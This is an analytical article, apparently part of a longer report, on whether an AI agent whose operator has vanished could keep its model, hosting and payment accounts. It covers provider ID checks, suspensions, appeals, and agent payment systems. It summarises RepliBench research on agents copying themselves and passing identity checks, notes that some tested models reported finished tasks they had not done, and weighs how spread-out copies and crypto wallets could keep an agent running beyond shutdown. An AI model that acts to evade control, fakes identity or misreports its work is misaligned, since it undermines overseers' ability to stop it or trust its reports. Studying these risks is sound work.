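OpenAI and Anthropic ask for a physical ID and may also ask for a selfie, which together are much stronger evidence than a card and a phone number. OpenAI accepts IDs only from countries on its list, and any selfie has to match the portrait on the ID. It rejects expired documents, photocopies, scans, screenshots and digital driving licences, and Anthropic rejects much the same things. An agent may well have a scan of its operator's passport, but neither company would accept it.

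The operator also needs access to the account, because OpenAI tells customers to sign in, start the check from the prompt or notice they received, and make sure the account's email address works. OpenAI's staff cannot override a failed check, but some customers can retry or appeal.

OpenAI asks a business for its legal name and address, and may also ask for a tax or registration number, official documents and proof that the person submitting them has the authority to do so. It may check the answers against official business or tax records. Anthropic asks for a legal name, address and registration number, as well as a photo ID, and possibly a live selfie, from the person who completes the check on the organisation's behalf.

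A registered company still needs a living person for identity checks, but that person is easier to replace. If the employee who set up an agent leaves, a colleague with the right authority can show their own passport, whereas a hobbyist who runs an agent alone has no colleague to do this.

OpenAI also lets each person verify only one account or organisation, and warns that multiple attempts may lead to blocked access. The rule was looser in April 2025, when one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*.

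Under the 2025 rule, an operator who lost a verified account could have verified a replacement about three months later. Under the present rule, even an operator who is alive and willing might be unable to replace it. A friend who wanted to take over the agent also couldn't verify a new account for it if they had already verified one of their own.

### When an agent needs a restricted model

OpenAI's 2025 checks applied to organisations that wanted access to certain future models. According to Gülen, OpenAI said a small minority of developers were deliberately violating its policies when using its API, and that verification would reduce unsafe use while keeping advanced models available to everyone else. OpenAI now also asks for verification before customers can use some products, features and programs.

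Customers who cannot yet verify their identity, and those OpenAI turns down, keep their existing access, so an abandoned agent that needs only its current model is unaffected.

Anthropic has several special programs for API customers, including one for cybersecurity work, and some of its models are not generally available. To get access to either, an administrator or owner of the organisation has to apply through a website called the Verification Portal, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*. If Anthropic approves, an administrator has to assign the program to a workspace, a section of the organisation's account with its own users and API traffic. If the operator disappeared between approval and assignment, the agent would be left without access.

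An agent can also lose access to these programs without doing anything wrong. Some programs limit the number of users, and if the organisation exceeds that limit, the assigned workspaces lose access until the number falls. Someone at a company could therefore cut off a forgotten agent by adding too many new colleagues.

An abandoned agent is most likely to need new access when its provider retires the model it uses. Calls to a retired model fail, even if the key is valid and the account has credit. Suppose this happened to the example agent 20 days after its operator disappeared, with $400 of its $600 left. If any customer could use the replacement, nobody would have to pass an identity check. The old key and credit would still work, so the agent would only need a new model name in its settings. Some agents can edit their own settings, or the operator could have listed a fallback model in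 advance.

If the only suitable replacement model is restricted, somebody has to apply for access. This probably won't affect an agent that sorts email or writes ordinary code, since Anthropic sells several capable models without an application. An agent that does security testing might have more difficulty finding a replacement, because a general model may refuse some of its work.

Shortly after Anthropic released its two most advanced models, the US government blocked foreign users from them. Anthropic had no immediate way to verify who its users were, so in June 2026 it withdrew both models for everyone, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026). An agent that relied on one of them would have stopped, whatever its operator's nationality, unless it had another model to switch to.

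### Checks on an existing account

Anthropic's routine integrity checks can affect long-standing paying customers who haven't asked for anything new. In November 2026, several users reported new identity prompts, and some said they had been paying for a year or longer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. Others described interruptions to their work in Claude Code.

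An account may still be closed after its holder passes an identity check. One user said they were approved on October 31 and that Anthropic closed the account after a second review on November 12. Another said Anthropic accepted a Chinese passport and later revoked access. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports similar complaints from people who used Russian documents.

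These are users' own accounts, and their experiences varied. Some people with Chinese passports said they could still use Claude after their checks. Anthropic's rules exclude people and businesses in unsupported regions such as China, as well as overseas companies controlled by owners in those regions. EconoTimes reports that accessing Claude from an unsupported region or reselling it without authorisation can also lead to an identity check. As of November 12, Anthropic had not published how many accounts it had checked or closed.

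Even if an abandoned agent's operator passed an identity check while alive, somebody still has to respond if Anthropic asks for another.

Anthropic allows several attempts at the identity check, because many failures come from a blurred photo or an unreadable document, and then offers a help form to customers who still fail. Customers can also appeal a ban. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reports that, when Anthropic introduced the checks, it said it might ban an account after verification for repeated policy violations, breaches of the terms of service, underage use, or having been created from an unsupported location.

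An ID check can be part of an appeal. In June 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson said that verification under the company's new privacy policy would apply to a small group of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, so that they could appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). This helps a customer whom Anthropic has flagged by mistake, but if the customer is dead, the flag stays on the account.

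### Do Anthropic's checks reach API customers?

The example agent uses an API key. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the July 8 changes, including a new passage on verification data, to people on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Techzine correctly reported that the revised policy did not apply to Team, Enterprise or API customers, but news reports from mid-2026 could give the impression that API customers were also exempt from these identity checks.

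But a privacy policy mainly covers how a company handles personal data. API customers have a separate contract, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which requires them to cooperate with reasonable requests for information that support compliance with its usage policy, including requests to verify their identity. Anthropic may suspend a customer it reasonably believes is using the service in violation of this part of the contract. It promises reasonable efforts to notify the customer in writing and to restore access once they have fixed the problem.

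In June, Anthropic's help page on verification covered only identity verification, and customers could take the selfie with a phone or a computer. By August, the page also covered business verification and mentioned only a phone for the selfie. Businesses are more likely to be API customers than people on personal Claude plans, so the addition suggests that Anthropic expects to check some commercial accounts. Its Verification Portal already handles applications from API organisations.

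API customers are therefore not exempt, though Anthropic may check them less often. The complaints that Meduza and EconoTimes reported seem to come mostly from people who use the chatbot or pay for a subscription. The example agent might never receive a request. If it did, its operator would be contractually required to answer, and Anthropic could suspend the account if the operator didn't.

### How agents have fared against identity checks

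If the operator can't respond to a check, the agent might try to pass it alone. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, studied this ability in April 2025 as part of research into whether an AI agent could copy itself across the internet and keep the copies running. Its paper, *RepliBench*, divides the problem into four parts: obtaining the model's trained parameters, getting money or computing power, installing the agent on new machines, and keeping it there.

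*RepliBench* tested five models on 86 tasks in 20 families, according to its abstract, although the institute's announcement gives the number of models as seven. The researchers ran the tests in a sealed environment and used simulated payment processors and cloud companies where they could. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when given the hardest versions of the tasks.

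Pass@10 is the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If each attempt has the same probability of success $p$, and the attempts don't affect one another, then

$$\text{pass@10} = 1 - (1 - p)^{10}.$$

A model needs a success rate of only about 6.7% per attempt to have a 50% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, so a model that fails 13 times out of 14 is still more likely than not to pass. Counting one success in ten attempts as a pass is sensible for an agent that can keep trying without consequences, but a provider may lock an account after a few failures. With only three attempts, the same model would have about a 20% chance of passing.

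Even by this generous measure, the models failed completely at a simple know-your-customer check, the kind banks use to verify their customers' identities. The institute concluded that the models would face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system without human help. The models also struggled to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

They did much better at tasks with clear, predictable interfaces. They could navigate cloud companies' websites, rent servers of a suitable size and make cryptocurrency payments. An abandoned agent with similar abilities might be able to rent a new server through an existing account, but not to open an account that required ID.

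Some failures may have occurred because the models were unwilling to do a task rather than unable. Models sometimes reported finishing a task when they had done nothing, or noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue. Others skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious. The scores may therefore understate the models' abilities, but an agent that refuses to fake an identity still ends up without an account.

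Later models did better overall. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. They were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there, and the institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

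An average of 60% over 11 kinds of task could include a much lower score on identity checks. An agent would also need to complete several steps in a row. If there were four, each with an independent 60% chance of success, it would complete all of them only about 13% of the time. The AI Security Institute cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could copy itself in the real world, or would try to without being told.

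The complete failure at the identity check is now more than a year and a half old, and the institute expected later models to do substantially better, so the agents of late 2026 may not fail the same test. A real check is harder than that test in at least one respect, because the provider can review an account again after approving it. An agent that got an account under a false identity could later lose it, along with any credit it had bought.

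## Why would a provider suspend an account that nobody is watching?

A provider may suspend an account even after confirming the customer's identity, because of what the account is doing or because someone complains about it. An operator who is still present can explain, fix the problem or appeal. An abandoned agent can lose its account even if it has done nothing wrong, because some hosting companies cut off a server when the customer doesn't answer a complaint.

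### What providers look for

Model providers look for use that breaks their rules. OpenAI lists scams, spam, harassment and inappropriate sharing of API keys among the common reasons for closing an account. It also closes some accounts whose holders ignore a warning or don't complete an identity check. It finds violations through automated systems, staff review and outside reports, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026).

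Unusual activity can also lead to a warning or a hold. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists abnormal usage patterns as one reason for a warning, and Anthropic may put a whole organisation on hold for "unusual activity". An agent stuck in a loop, like the one that kept duplicating its AWS servers, could look much like a thief using a stolen key.

Hosting companies deal with a lot of fraud. Hostinger's *Transparency Report* for 2024–2025 says that 4,143 of the 6,875 actions the company took on its own initiative were for fraud. Outsiders sent Hostinger 25 notices about fraud and 16,265 about phishing, the use of fake messages or websites to steal passwords. That makes sense if much of the fraud involved payments, since a host can spot a suspicious card that the public never sees.

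A complaint to one company can also lead to action by another. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp. An agent that sent scam messages on one service could therefore lose its model account on another.

The number of accounts Anthropic bans has risen steeply. It banned 690,000 in the first half of 2025, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and 1.45 million in the second half, according to *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In July 2026, Anthropic reported 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. These totals don't separate API customers from people who use the chatbot, so they are weak evidence of the risk to an agent with an API key. OpenAI's European figures cover ChatGPT, Sora and its developer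 forum but not the API, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*.

### From a complaint to a locked server

Suppose the example agent runs on a Hetzner server and someone reports it for hosting a phishing page. Hetzner's *Digital Services Act* sets out what happens next:

1. Hetzner tells the customer about the report and sends a form for the reply.
2. The customer has until a set deadline to remove the page and explain how they did so, or to explain why the report is wrong.
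3. If the deadline passes without a reply, Hetzner sends an automatic reminder.
4. A member of the abuse team checks the page and may lock the server's IP address, the number that other computers use to reach it.
5. The lock stays until the customer removes the page, sends an explanation, or both.

The server might still be switched on after step 4, but if it had no other address, the agent could no longer call its model.

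Hetzner's manual check gives an abandoned agent some protection, because staff may see that a page is harmless. Other hosts allow less time and may not check at all. Contabo's *Are There Any Restrictions on The Content Allowed on My Server?* gives customers 24 hours to solve the problem and reply. The small host SolidVPS also allows 24 hours and then suspends the server automatically, according to its *My service was suspended due to an abuse claim*. If the customer replies in time, the service continues while SolidVPS follows up.

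AWS also warns of action after 24 hours, but it is more flexible with customers who reply. They can dispute the notice or ask for more time, according to AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs*. AWS sends notices to the account's main email address and to a separate security contact, if the customer has named one. According to its *Abuse reporting FAQs*, customers resolve many complaints themselves, and AWS tries to use the least invasive suspension when it needs one.

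An agent with access to the operator's inbox might be able to answer a complaint itself, because hosts generally ask for an explanation rather than proof of identity. The German host netcup wants a detailed list of the clean-up steps, confirmation that all malicious files are gone, and a plan to prevent another incident. It won't accept a message like "Problem solved, please reactivate". A capable agent could probably write a suitable reply, but it would have to do so before the host cut off its server, and it would have to judge correctly whether its own behaviour had caused the complaint.

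### When the complaint is wrong

On Christmas Eve 2025, a Hetzner customer received a notice that their server appeared to be scanning other machines, which attackers do to find weak ones. The customer ran relays for Tor, a volunteer network that hides its users' locations. By their account in *Alleged Netscan Hetzner* (2025), most of the traffic was connections to other Tor relays, which looked suspicious because the addresses were in sequence, and a file-sharing program looking for nearby computers also contributed.

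The notice gave a deadline of December 27, but the customer understood that Hetzner's staff were on leave until the 29th, and the link for an automatic recheck didn't work. Hetzner locked the server's address for about ten hours on Christmas Day, before the deadline. The customer got the lock removed by contacting Hetzner's network team, but a separate abuse report was still open, so the customer expected Hetzner might lock the address again.

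If the customer had died in November, the innocent explanation would have been just as true, but nobody would have given it to Hetzner.

Complaints can also be deliberately false. In October 2024, an attacker forged the sender's address on network traffic so that Tor relays appeared to be scanning other people's machines. This triggered automated complaints to Hetzner, OVH and other hosts, some of which suspended or blocked relays that had sent none of the traffic. *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024) reports that investigators found the source and shut it down on November 7. Only a few relays went offline, but their operators still had to get their accounts back, and the Tor Project advised them to reply to their hosts and gave them a template. An abandoned relay would have had nobody to reply, even though nothing on its server needed fixing.

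An abandoned server may also attract more justified complaints as its software ages. Akamai's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists 13,973 cases from outside notices in the first half of 2025. The largest category, with 3,381 cases, was warnings about open services, which are programs exposed to the internet that attackers might exploit. A customer can receive such a warning without having attacked or deceived anybody. Akamai's system sends the customer a ticket, which they can contest. For some types of complaint, it can automatically restrict the server's network access if the customer doesn't respond.

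### When an API key leaks

An agent that publishes its own code could accidentally include its API key. If the example agent did this on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, GitHub's scanner would look for the key and report it to the model provider. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* says that Anthropic then deactivates the key automatically and emails the user. When OpenAI joined the same scheme, GitHub (2021) reported that the whole process took a few seconds. OpenAI also disables keys that it finds elsewhere on the public internet or inside an app.

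Suspension protects customers from potentially huge bills. Tech Newsday's *Researchers identify thousands of live Google API keys with Gemini access* reports that one Google Cloud user, who normally spent $180 a month, said a thief had used their key to run up $82,314.44 in two days. A thief with the example agent's key could use up its credit in hours and then, with auto-reload on, run up charges on the operator's card.

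An operator who sees the email can log in, create a new key and copy it to the server, perhaps within minutes. If the agent has been abandoned, nobody does this and all its model calls fail from then on, although the account is in good standing. If the agent had $600 of credit, the credit would sit unused until it expired, and auto-reload could then buy more that the agent couldn't use either.

Some customers have more than one key. Anthropic recommends separate keys for development, testing and live use, so that disabling one doesn't stop everything. But a spare key helps an abandoned agent only if the operator had already put it on the server.

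Hosting keys can leak too. When GitHub finds a valid DigitalOcean key, DigitalOcean revokes it and emails the customer, according to GitHub (2022). Customers use these keys to manage their servers, so the agent's existing server should keep running, but the agent could no longer use the revoked key to rent another.

### What an appeal asks for

Anthropic customers who think a ban is wrong have to log in with the banned account to see the appeal form. If Anthropic has put their organisation on hold, they log in and click a button to request a review. The agent can't do either with its API key.

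OpenAI puts an appeal link in the email that announces the ban, and has a public form for people who can't get to that email. The form asks for the user and organisation IDs, how the customer was using the account, and any steps taken to fix the problem. If there were unauthorised charges, it also asks for their dates and amounts, the card's last four digits, the bank's name and the billing postcode. A relative with the operator's bank statements could find some of this, but might not know what the agent had been doing.

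If the provider has banned the agent's only model account, the agent couldn't easily write the appeal itself, because the program on the server would have no model to write with.

Most appeals fail, but tens of thousands of people have recovered their accounts by appealing. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11%. In the previous six months, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3%. The higher rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it reviewed appeals more generously.

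When a provider suspends an account by mistake, a quick response can shorten the outage. On May 19, 2026, Google Cloud wrongly suspended the account of Railway, a company that runs other developers' apps, according to *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026). Railway's monitoring detected failures at 22:10 UTC, and its staff found the cause nine minutes later. They filed an emergency ticket at 22:22, and Google restored access at 22:29, according to webhosting.today (2026). Railway's staff then spent more than nine hours fully restoring service. Railway said the suspension was part of an automated action that affected many accounts, but Google gave no public explanation, according to InfoQ (2026). An abandoned agent suspended in the same action would have had nobody to file a ticket, or to restart its server if the server didn't come back by itself.

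Providers sometimes reverse mistaken suspensions for everyone affected. On June 5, 2026, OpenAI incorrectly suspended some accounts and restored them the same day, according to the status messages in Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026). An abandoned agent could have resumed work after a few hours of failed calls.

The user Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, complained that an early appeal had led to a final refusal, while people who waited got their accounts back. OpenAI's support staff replied that this ban came a day before the mass suspension and that a specialist team had reviewed it manually. If so, the appeal probably wasn't why the user stayed banned.

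### An agent that lost its publishing accounts

An agent may also depend on accounts with websites where it publishes or looks for work. In the blog post *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, samiopenlife, which describes itself as an AI agent, reports that all five of its channels for finding readers or work had failed within about 40 days.

The agent had written regularly for about 30 days on DEV, a blogging site for programmers, when the site banned its account and its API key stopped working. It moved to the Japanese site Zenn, which suspended it. On Qiita, another Japanese site, it kept its account but hit limits on how often it could post. The other two channels were job markets for agents. One rejected all its bids, and the other never produced any work.

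The post is a weak source because it is the agent's own account, asks readers for money, and includes no messages from the sites. The agent reports that DEV and Zenn gave no reasons, so it's unclear whether they objected to AI-written posts, the number of posts, or something else. The job markets seem to have had little demand for the agent, which isn't the same as enforcement.

Still, the pattern is plausible. The agent lost access to sites where strangers could see and report its posts, while the model access someone was paying for kept working for all 79 days. An abandoned agent that needs customers has to deal with strangers, which exposes it to complaints that a private agent would not receive.

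### How long could a quiet account last?

An agent that sorts files on a paid-up server and never contacts anyone may give its host no reason to look. Contabo doesn't check what customers use their servers for unless there is a violation of German law or its terms. Akamai moderates content only in response to outside notices. Hetzner monitors network traffic for signs of scanning and attacks, but a file-sorting agent shouldn't produce any.

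Model providers watch use more closely, because they process every request. But an agent that does the same harmless work every day doesn't change its behaviour when its operator dies, so its account may look like any other customer's. Anthropic could still select the account for a routine identity check.

There is little evidence on how long such accounts last. Anthropic's reports count bans but don't give the age of the accounts or show whether anyone was looking after them. The closest evidence is a key that Truffle Security, a security company, reported to Google in November 2025. Someone had put the key on a web page years earlier for a harmless purpose. It still worked, and it had since gained access to Google's Gemini models without anyone changing it. This shows that a forgotten key can remain valid for years, but not that an unattended account would survive years of daily use. Google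 has since said that it blocks leaked keys when they are used to access Gemini.

Even a small risk adds up if nobody can respond. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an account has a 2% chance each month of receiving a complaint or warning that leads to suspension unless someone answers it. The chance that an abandoned account survives $n$ months is then

$$0.98^n,$$

which is about 78% after one year and 48% after three. An operator who successfully answered nine out of ten of these notices would cut the monthly risk to 0.2%, and the account would have a 93% chance of lasting three years.

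## Can an agent open and pay for accounts by itself?

An agent that could open new accounts would depend less on its old ones. If a host suspended its server over an unanswered complaint, the agent could rent another. In 2026, Cloudflare, a company that hosts and protects websites, announced several services that let agents sign up and pay for things with little human help. Most of these still need a person to set them up, and some are barely available yet. A few other companies sell model calls or servers for cryptocurrency, which an agent can spend without a bank.

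### Signing up through Stripe

On April 30, 2026, Cloudflare and the payment company Stripe launched a protocol for agents that build websites and apps. To put an app online, an agent needs an account, a way to pay and an API token, which works much like an API key. The protocol has three parts, according to Cloudflare (2026):

- **Discovery.** The agent runs a command that returns a catalogue of services, and chooses the ones it needs.
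- **Authorisation.** The user has already logged in to Stripe, so Stripe vouches for their identity. If the user's email address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one and sends back credentials for the agent to use.
- **Payment.** Stripe gives Cloudflare a payment token, which Cloudflare uses to bill the customer. The agent never sees the card number.

The agent can then start a paid subscription, register a domain and put the app online without anyone visiting a website or copying a key.

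According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy*, a person still has to log in to Stripe, accept the terms of service, set up billing, and decide whether to merge the agent's changes into the main code. If the Stripe account already has a card, the agent can use it. Otherwise, the agent has to ask for one.

By default, Stripe limits the agent to $100 a month with any one provider. The example agent's $20 server would fit under this limit, but its model calls cost $300 a month, so they would stop after ten days if it bought them all from one provider through Stripe. The limit doesn't cap the agent's total spending. Stripe's catalogue has several dozen providers, and an agent that spent the full amount with 30 of them would cost its operator $3,000 a month.

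Agents can also buy the wrong thing or overspend. InfoQ quotes a Hacker News commenter who said that in Cloudflare's own demonstration video, the user asked for superseal.club and the agent took superseal.cc. Patrick Hughes, a developer, warned that an agent repeating a failed request overnight could turn a $5 task into a $400 bill. The default limit would cap the charges at $100 if they all came from one provider. An operator would probably notice either mistake, but an agent running without one might renew the wrong domain for years.

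The protocol could help an abandoned agent add a new service while the operator's Stripe login and card still worked. It would help much less with replacing a suspended account, because Stripe would vouch for the same person with the same email address. Cloudflare would presumably find the existing account and ask its owner to grant access instead of creating a new one. A new provider might also require a person to accept its terms.

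Other companies with signed-in users can take Stripe's place in the protocol. A company that sells a programming agent, for example, could vouch for its customers and have Cloudflare create accounts for them. That gives the agent more ways to sign up, but each one starts with a human customer.

In May 2026, InfoQ reported that the three largest cloud companies, AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, all required a human to create an account and manage its credentials. The next month, AWS added agent payments to CloudFront, its service for delivering web content. According to The Defiant, this lets publishers charge agents for each request. It doesn't let an agent open an AWS account.

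### An account that lasts an hour

Cloudflare also offers accounts that need no sign-up at all. Chatterjee (2026), in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, explains that agents working in the background often got stuck when they reached a login page, because nobody was there to click through it. Since June 19, 2026, they have been able to skip that page:

1. The agent tries to deploy a program with Wrangler, Cloudflare's command-line tool, without being logged in.
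2. Wrangler prints a message about a temporary option.
3. The agent tries again with that option. Cloudflare creates a temporary account, supplies an API token and puts the program online.
4. Cloudflare also returns a link, which the agent can pass to a human who wants to keep the account.
5. If nobody claims the account within 60 minutes, it expires.

This lets an agent test its work on the real internet, find mistakes and try again. Chatterjee expects agents to use these deployments as cheap, throwaway places for trial and error.

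An abandoned agent could do the same, but its website would be gone by the next morning. Somebody has to claim the account at the end, and an abandoned agent has no one to send the link to.

### How an x402 payment works

An agent doesn't always need an account to buy something. x402 is an open protocol that lets a program pay for a single web request, usually in a stablecoin such as USDC. It is named after the HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required".

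Small online payments never caught on with people. In their survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the effort of deciding whether each page is worth a few cents. An agent can make that decision almost instantly, under spending rules its operator set in advance.

Suppose the example agent wants to buy one model call for 2 cents:

1. The agent sends its request to the seller's server.
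2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the currency it accepts and the address to pay.
3. The agent's program checks the price against its spending rules. If the price is acceptable, it signs a payment with its wallet's private key, the secret that controls the money.
4. The agent sends the request again with the signed payment attached.
5. The server passes the payment to a facilitator, a service that checks that the signature is valid and the amount is right.
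6. The facilitator submits the payment to a blockchain, which moves 2 cents of USDC from the agent's wallet to the seller's. The server returns the model's answer.

InfoQ (2026) describes the same basic exchange, in which the buyer supplies proof of payment and a facilitator verifies it. None of the steps requires a name, an email address or a password. In *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, Lohe, Ridgely and Papper explain that the buyer needs no account because the payment serves as the credential.

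Anthropic's API returns HTTP status code 402 for billing problems, which a person usually has to fix. The x402 protocol uses the same code, but its response includes payment instructions for the agent.

stock3's *Why Cloudflare Is Betting on Stablecoins for Agentic Payments* points out that card fees would make such small payments impractical. At 2 cents a call, the example agent's $10 a day would buy 500 calls. If a card processor charged 30 cents per payment, the seller would pay $150 in fees to collect $10.

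A stolen wallet private key is more dangerous than a stolen API key, which the provider can disable and the customer can replace. A thief with the private key can send the wallet's whole balance elsewhere, and blockchain payments generally can't be reversed.

Tax could make sellers less willing to deal with anonymous agents. European businesses may need to know where a buyer is to charge the right value added tax, and InfoQ reported that neither Cloudflare nor AWS had explained how sellers should handle this or issue invoices. Sellers might therefore ask buyers to identify themselves, which would bring back the step that x402 removes.

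### How much of Cloudflare's payment system is live?

Cloudflare is building one product for companies that sell to agents and another for agents that buy. Its Monetization Gateway, announced in July 2026, lets website owners charge for pages, data or software tools through x402. The gateway entered a closed beta on September 30 for eligible buyers and sellers in the US. *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that payments are in USDC on Base, a blockchain run by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and that Cloudflare plans to make the gateway widely available by early 2027.

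A few sellers already use it. Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) names Ceramic.ai, Stocktwits and Cloudflare's own AI Gateway, which programs use to call AI models. AI Gateway uses it to charge agents for tokens, so an agent in the beta can use money from a wallet to buy model calls from a large, established company.

Unlike prepaid credits from Anthropic or OpenAI, the USDC in that wallet wouldn't expire after a year. But the beta is closed, so the operator would have to get the agent in before disappearing. Otherwise, the agent would have to wait for the general launch.

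Cloudflare Wallets, the product for buyers, is much less complete. Papper's *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* describes two kinds of wallet. A person with a Cloudflare account will have an Account Wallet that they can add money to. They will be able to create Virtual Wallets for their agents and give each one an allowance, a maximum payment size and a list of approved sellers. An agent that reaches its limit will have to ask a human to raise it.

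Cloudflare announced the wallets in August 2026, but nobody could put money in one yet. Customers could only reserve a handle, a username for the future wallet, and were limited to one per account. People soon complained that others had taken handles they had no claim to, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026).

InfoQ also criticises the planned spending controls for covering single payments but not sequences of payments. An allowance would limit the total, but it wouldn't stop an agent from buying the same data 40 times if each purchase was small and the seller was on the approved list.

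These wallets work better for an operator who is away for a weekend than for one who never comes back. Suppose the operator limits the example agent to $200 a month. The agent needs $320, so it would run short each month even if the Account Wallet held $10,000. Earning more wouldn't help, because only a human can raise the limit.

The handle can also serve as an identity, which will let an agent tell a seller which Cloudflare account it belongs to. Papper says that this will be optional and that sellers can decide whether they prefer agents they can identify. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, described the identity as "a link to the human or organization that owns them", according to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Issues AI Agents a Wallet and Identity* (2026). If the agent has been abandoned, that link would lead to an owner who no longer responds.

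Customers can pay Cloudflare's own bills in stablecoins without one of the new wallets. According to Cloudflare's documentation, a customer chooses cryptocurrency at checkout, connects an existing wallet through a page run by Stripe and signs a permit. Cloudflare then charges the wallet each billing cycle. The customer has to act again only if the wallet runs out of money or they revoke the permit.

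For an abandoned agent, this may be the most useful of Cloudflare's payment services. Unlike a card, a wallet doesn't expire or depend on a bank. If the example agent's program ran on Cloudflare for $20 a month, a wallet holding $1,200 could pay the hosting bill for five years. Somebody has to connect the wallet first, but an agent with a browser and the wallet's key might be able to do that itself.

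### Buying model calls and servers with cryptocurrency

An agent has no legal identity of its own, which it would need to open a bank account. But Qu and colleagues name two companies that sell model access and accept cryptocurrency, OpenRouter and AI/ML API. They also mention cloud services that rent out computing for cryptocurrency, but describe these as still emerging.

A company that accepts cryptocurrency such as USDC can still ask for an email address, a phone number or a passport, and Qu and colleagues don't discuss whether these sellers do. An x402 seller can answer a request from any wallet that pays, but OpenRouter sells through accounts. If OpenRouter suspended the operator's account, the agent couldn't use the money in its wallet to restore it.

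Conway Cloud is meant for agents that pay their own costs. Each agent runs on a Linux virtual machine and buys computing and model calls with credits, which it pays for in USDC. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a blog post by Tiphis published in the name of an agent called Fortune Cat, describes more than 230 hours of operating this way. Fortune Cat had about $7.61 left, which would keep the example agent running for about 17 hours.

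Fortune Cat checks its balance regularly. When the balance falls below $1, it switches to a mode that uses less computing, and below 10 cents it sends distress signals. It also uses a model that, by its own estimate, costs about 90% less than GPT-4. It started 371 other agents to work for it, but all of them had stopped by the time of the post, some because it had given them too little money.

According to Tiphis, there is no grace period, so the agent stops when its credits run out. For an agent without an operator, this is simpler than a large host's billing because there are no invoices to answer, but a single late payment could shut the agent down for good.

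The post is weak evidence of how well this works, because Tiphis asks readers for tips and nothing in the post shows how much a human helped. Tiphis says its creator can see everything it does, so it didn't start on its own. It mentions no identity check, but one customer's experience doesn't establish what Conway requires of its customers or their creators.

### Does a wallet make an agent independent?

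Allen and colleagues list five misconceptions about AI and cryptocurrency, including the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous because it can then earn and spend money and so survive on its own. Companies that sell wallets for agents often describe them this way. Allen and colleagues aren't hostile to cryptocurrency in general, and one of the survey's editors is chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, a blockchain company.

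The paper distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. An agent has "intelligence autonomy" if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules. It has "execution autonomy" if nobody can easily tamper with it or shut it down, which is what people usually mean when they call a blockchain program autonomous. Modern agents already have a good deal of intelligence autonomy. Giving an agent a wallet adds to neither kind, because money doesn't make the model more capable and an administrator can still switch off the server.

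In their view, the agent gains the ability to make payments without waiting for a human to approve each one. It doesn't need a blockchain for that. Stripe's protocol with Cloudflare, for example, lets an agent spend from an ordinary card.

Qu and colleagues give less weight to the power to switch off a server. They answer the objection that cloud companies, platforms and governments will prevent self-sovereign agents by arguing that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". An agent could spread its work across several hosts or countries, and a wallet would free it from relying on a single sponsor. Strict rules at most hosts would make such agents rarer but not eliminate them, because an agent needs only a few hosts that will accept it.

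The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they consider different kinds of agent. Allen and colleagues ask what a wallet does for an agent on an ordinary server, while Qu and colleagues consider an agent that also copies itself. The survey warns about "unstoppable autonomous agents" and treats as an open question how anyone could shut down an agent on infrastructure that no single party controls.

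Copies could make a large difference. Suppose that each host has a 20% chance of shutting the agent down in a given year. An agent with one host has a 20% chance of losing its only server. If it has copies at three hosts, and the hosts act independently, the chance that it loses all of them in that year is

$$0.2^3 = 0.008,$$

or 0.8%. The example agent could keep two spare copies idle for another $40 a month.

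But the hosts might not act independently. If the copies sent the same unwanted messages, they would attract the same complaints. The copies might also depend on the same model provider, and then a ban by that provider would stop all three. The agent would also first have to get accounts at all three hosts.

The money can be a shared weakness too. Circle and Tether, which issue the two largest dollar stablecoins, can freeze the coins in a wallet and do so when sanctions require it, according to Allen and colleagues. Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable the wallet itself at the level of the blockchain's own rules, but an agent whose $10,000 of USDC was frozen would still be unable to pay for anything. A harmless agent that sorts files probably won't have its coins frozen. An agent could instead hold a cryptocurrency that has no issuer, but its value could fall sharply just before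 a bill was due.

It also matters who else can use the wallet. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent that makes copies of itself. Each copy can have its own wallet and keep what it earns. All the copies can share one wallet with the developer, who can stop them by withdrawing the money. Or each copy can keep a private wallet and pay part of its surplus into a shared one. They expect the two arrangements with a shared wallet to appear first, because developers make money from them.

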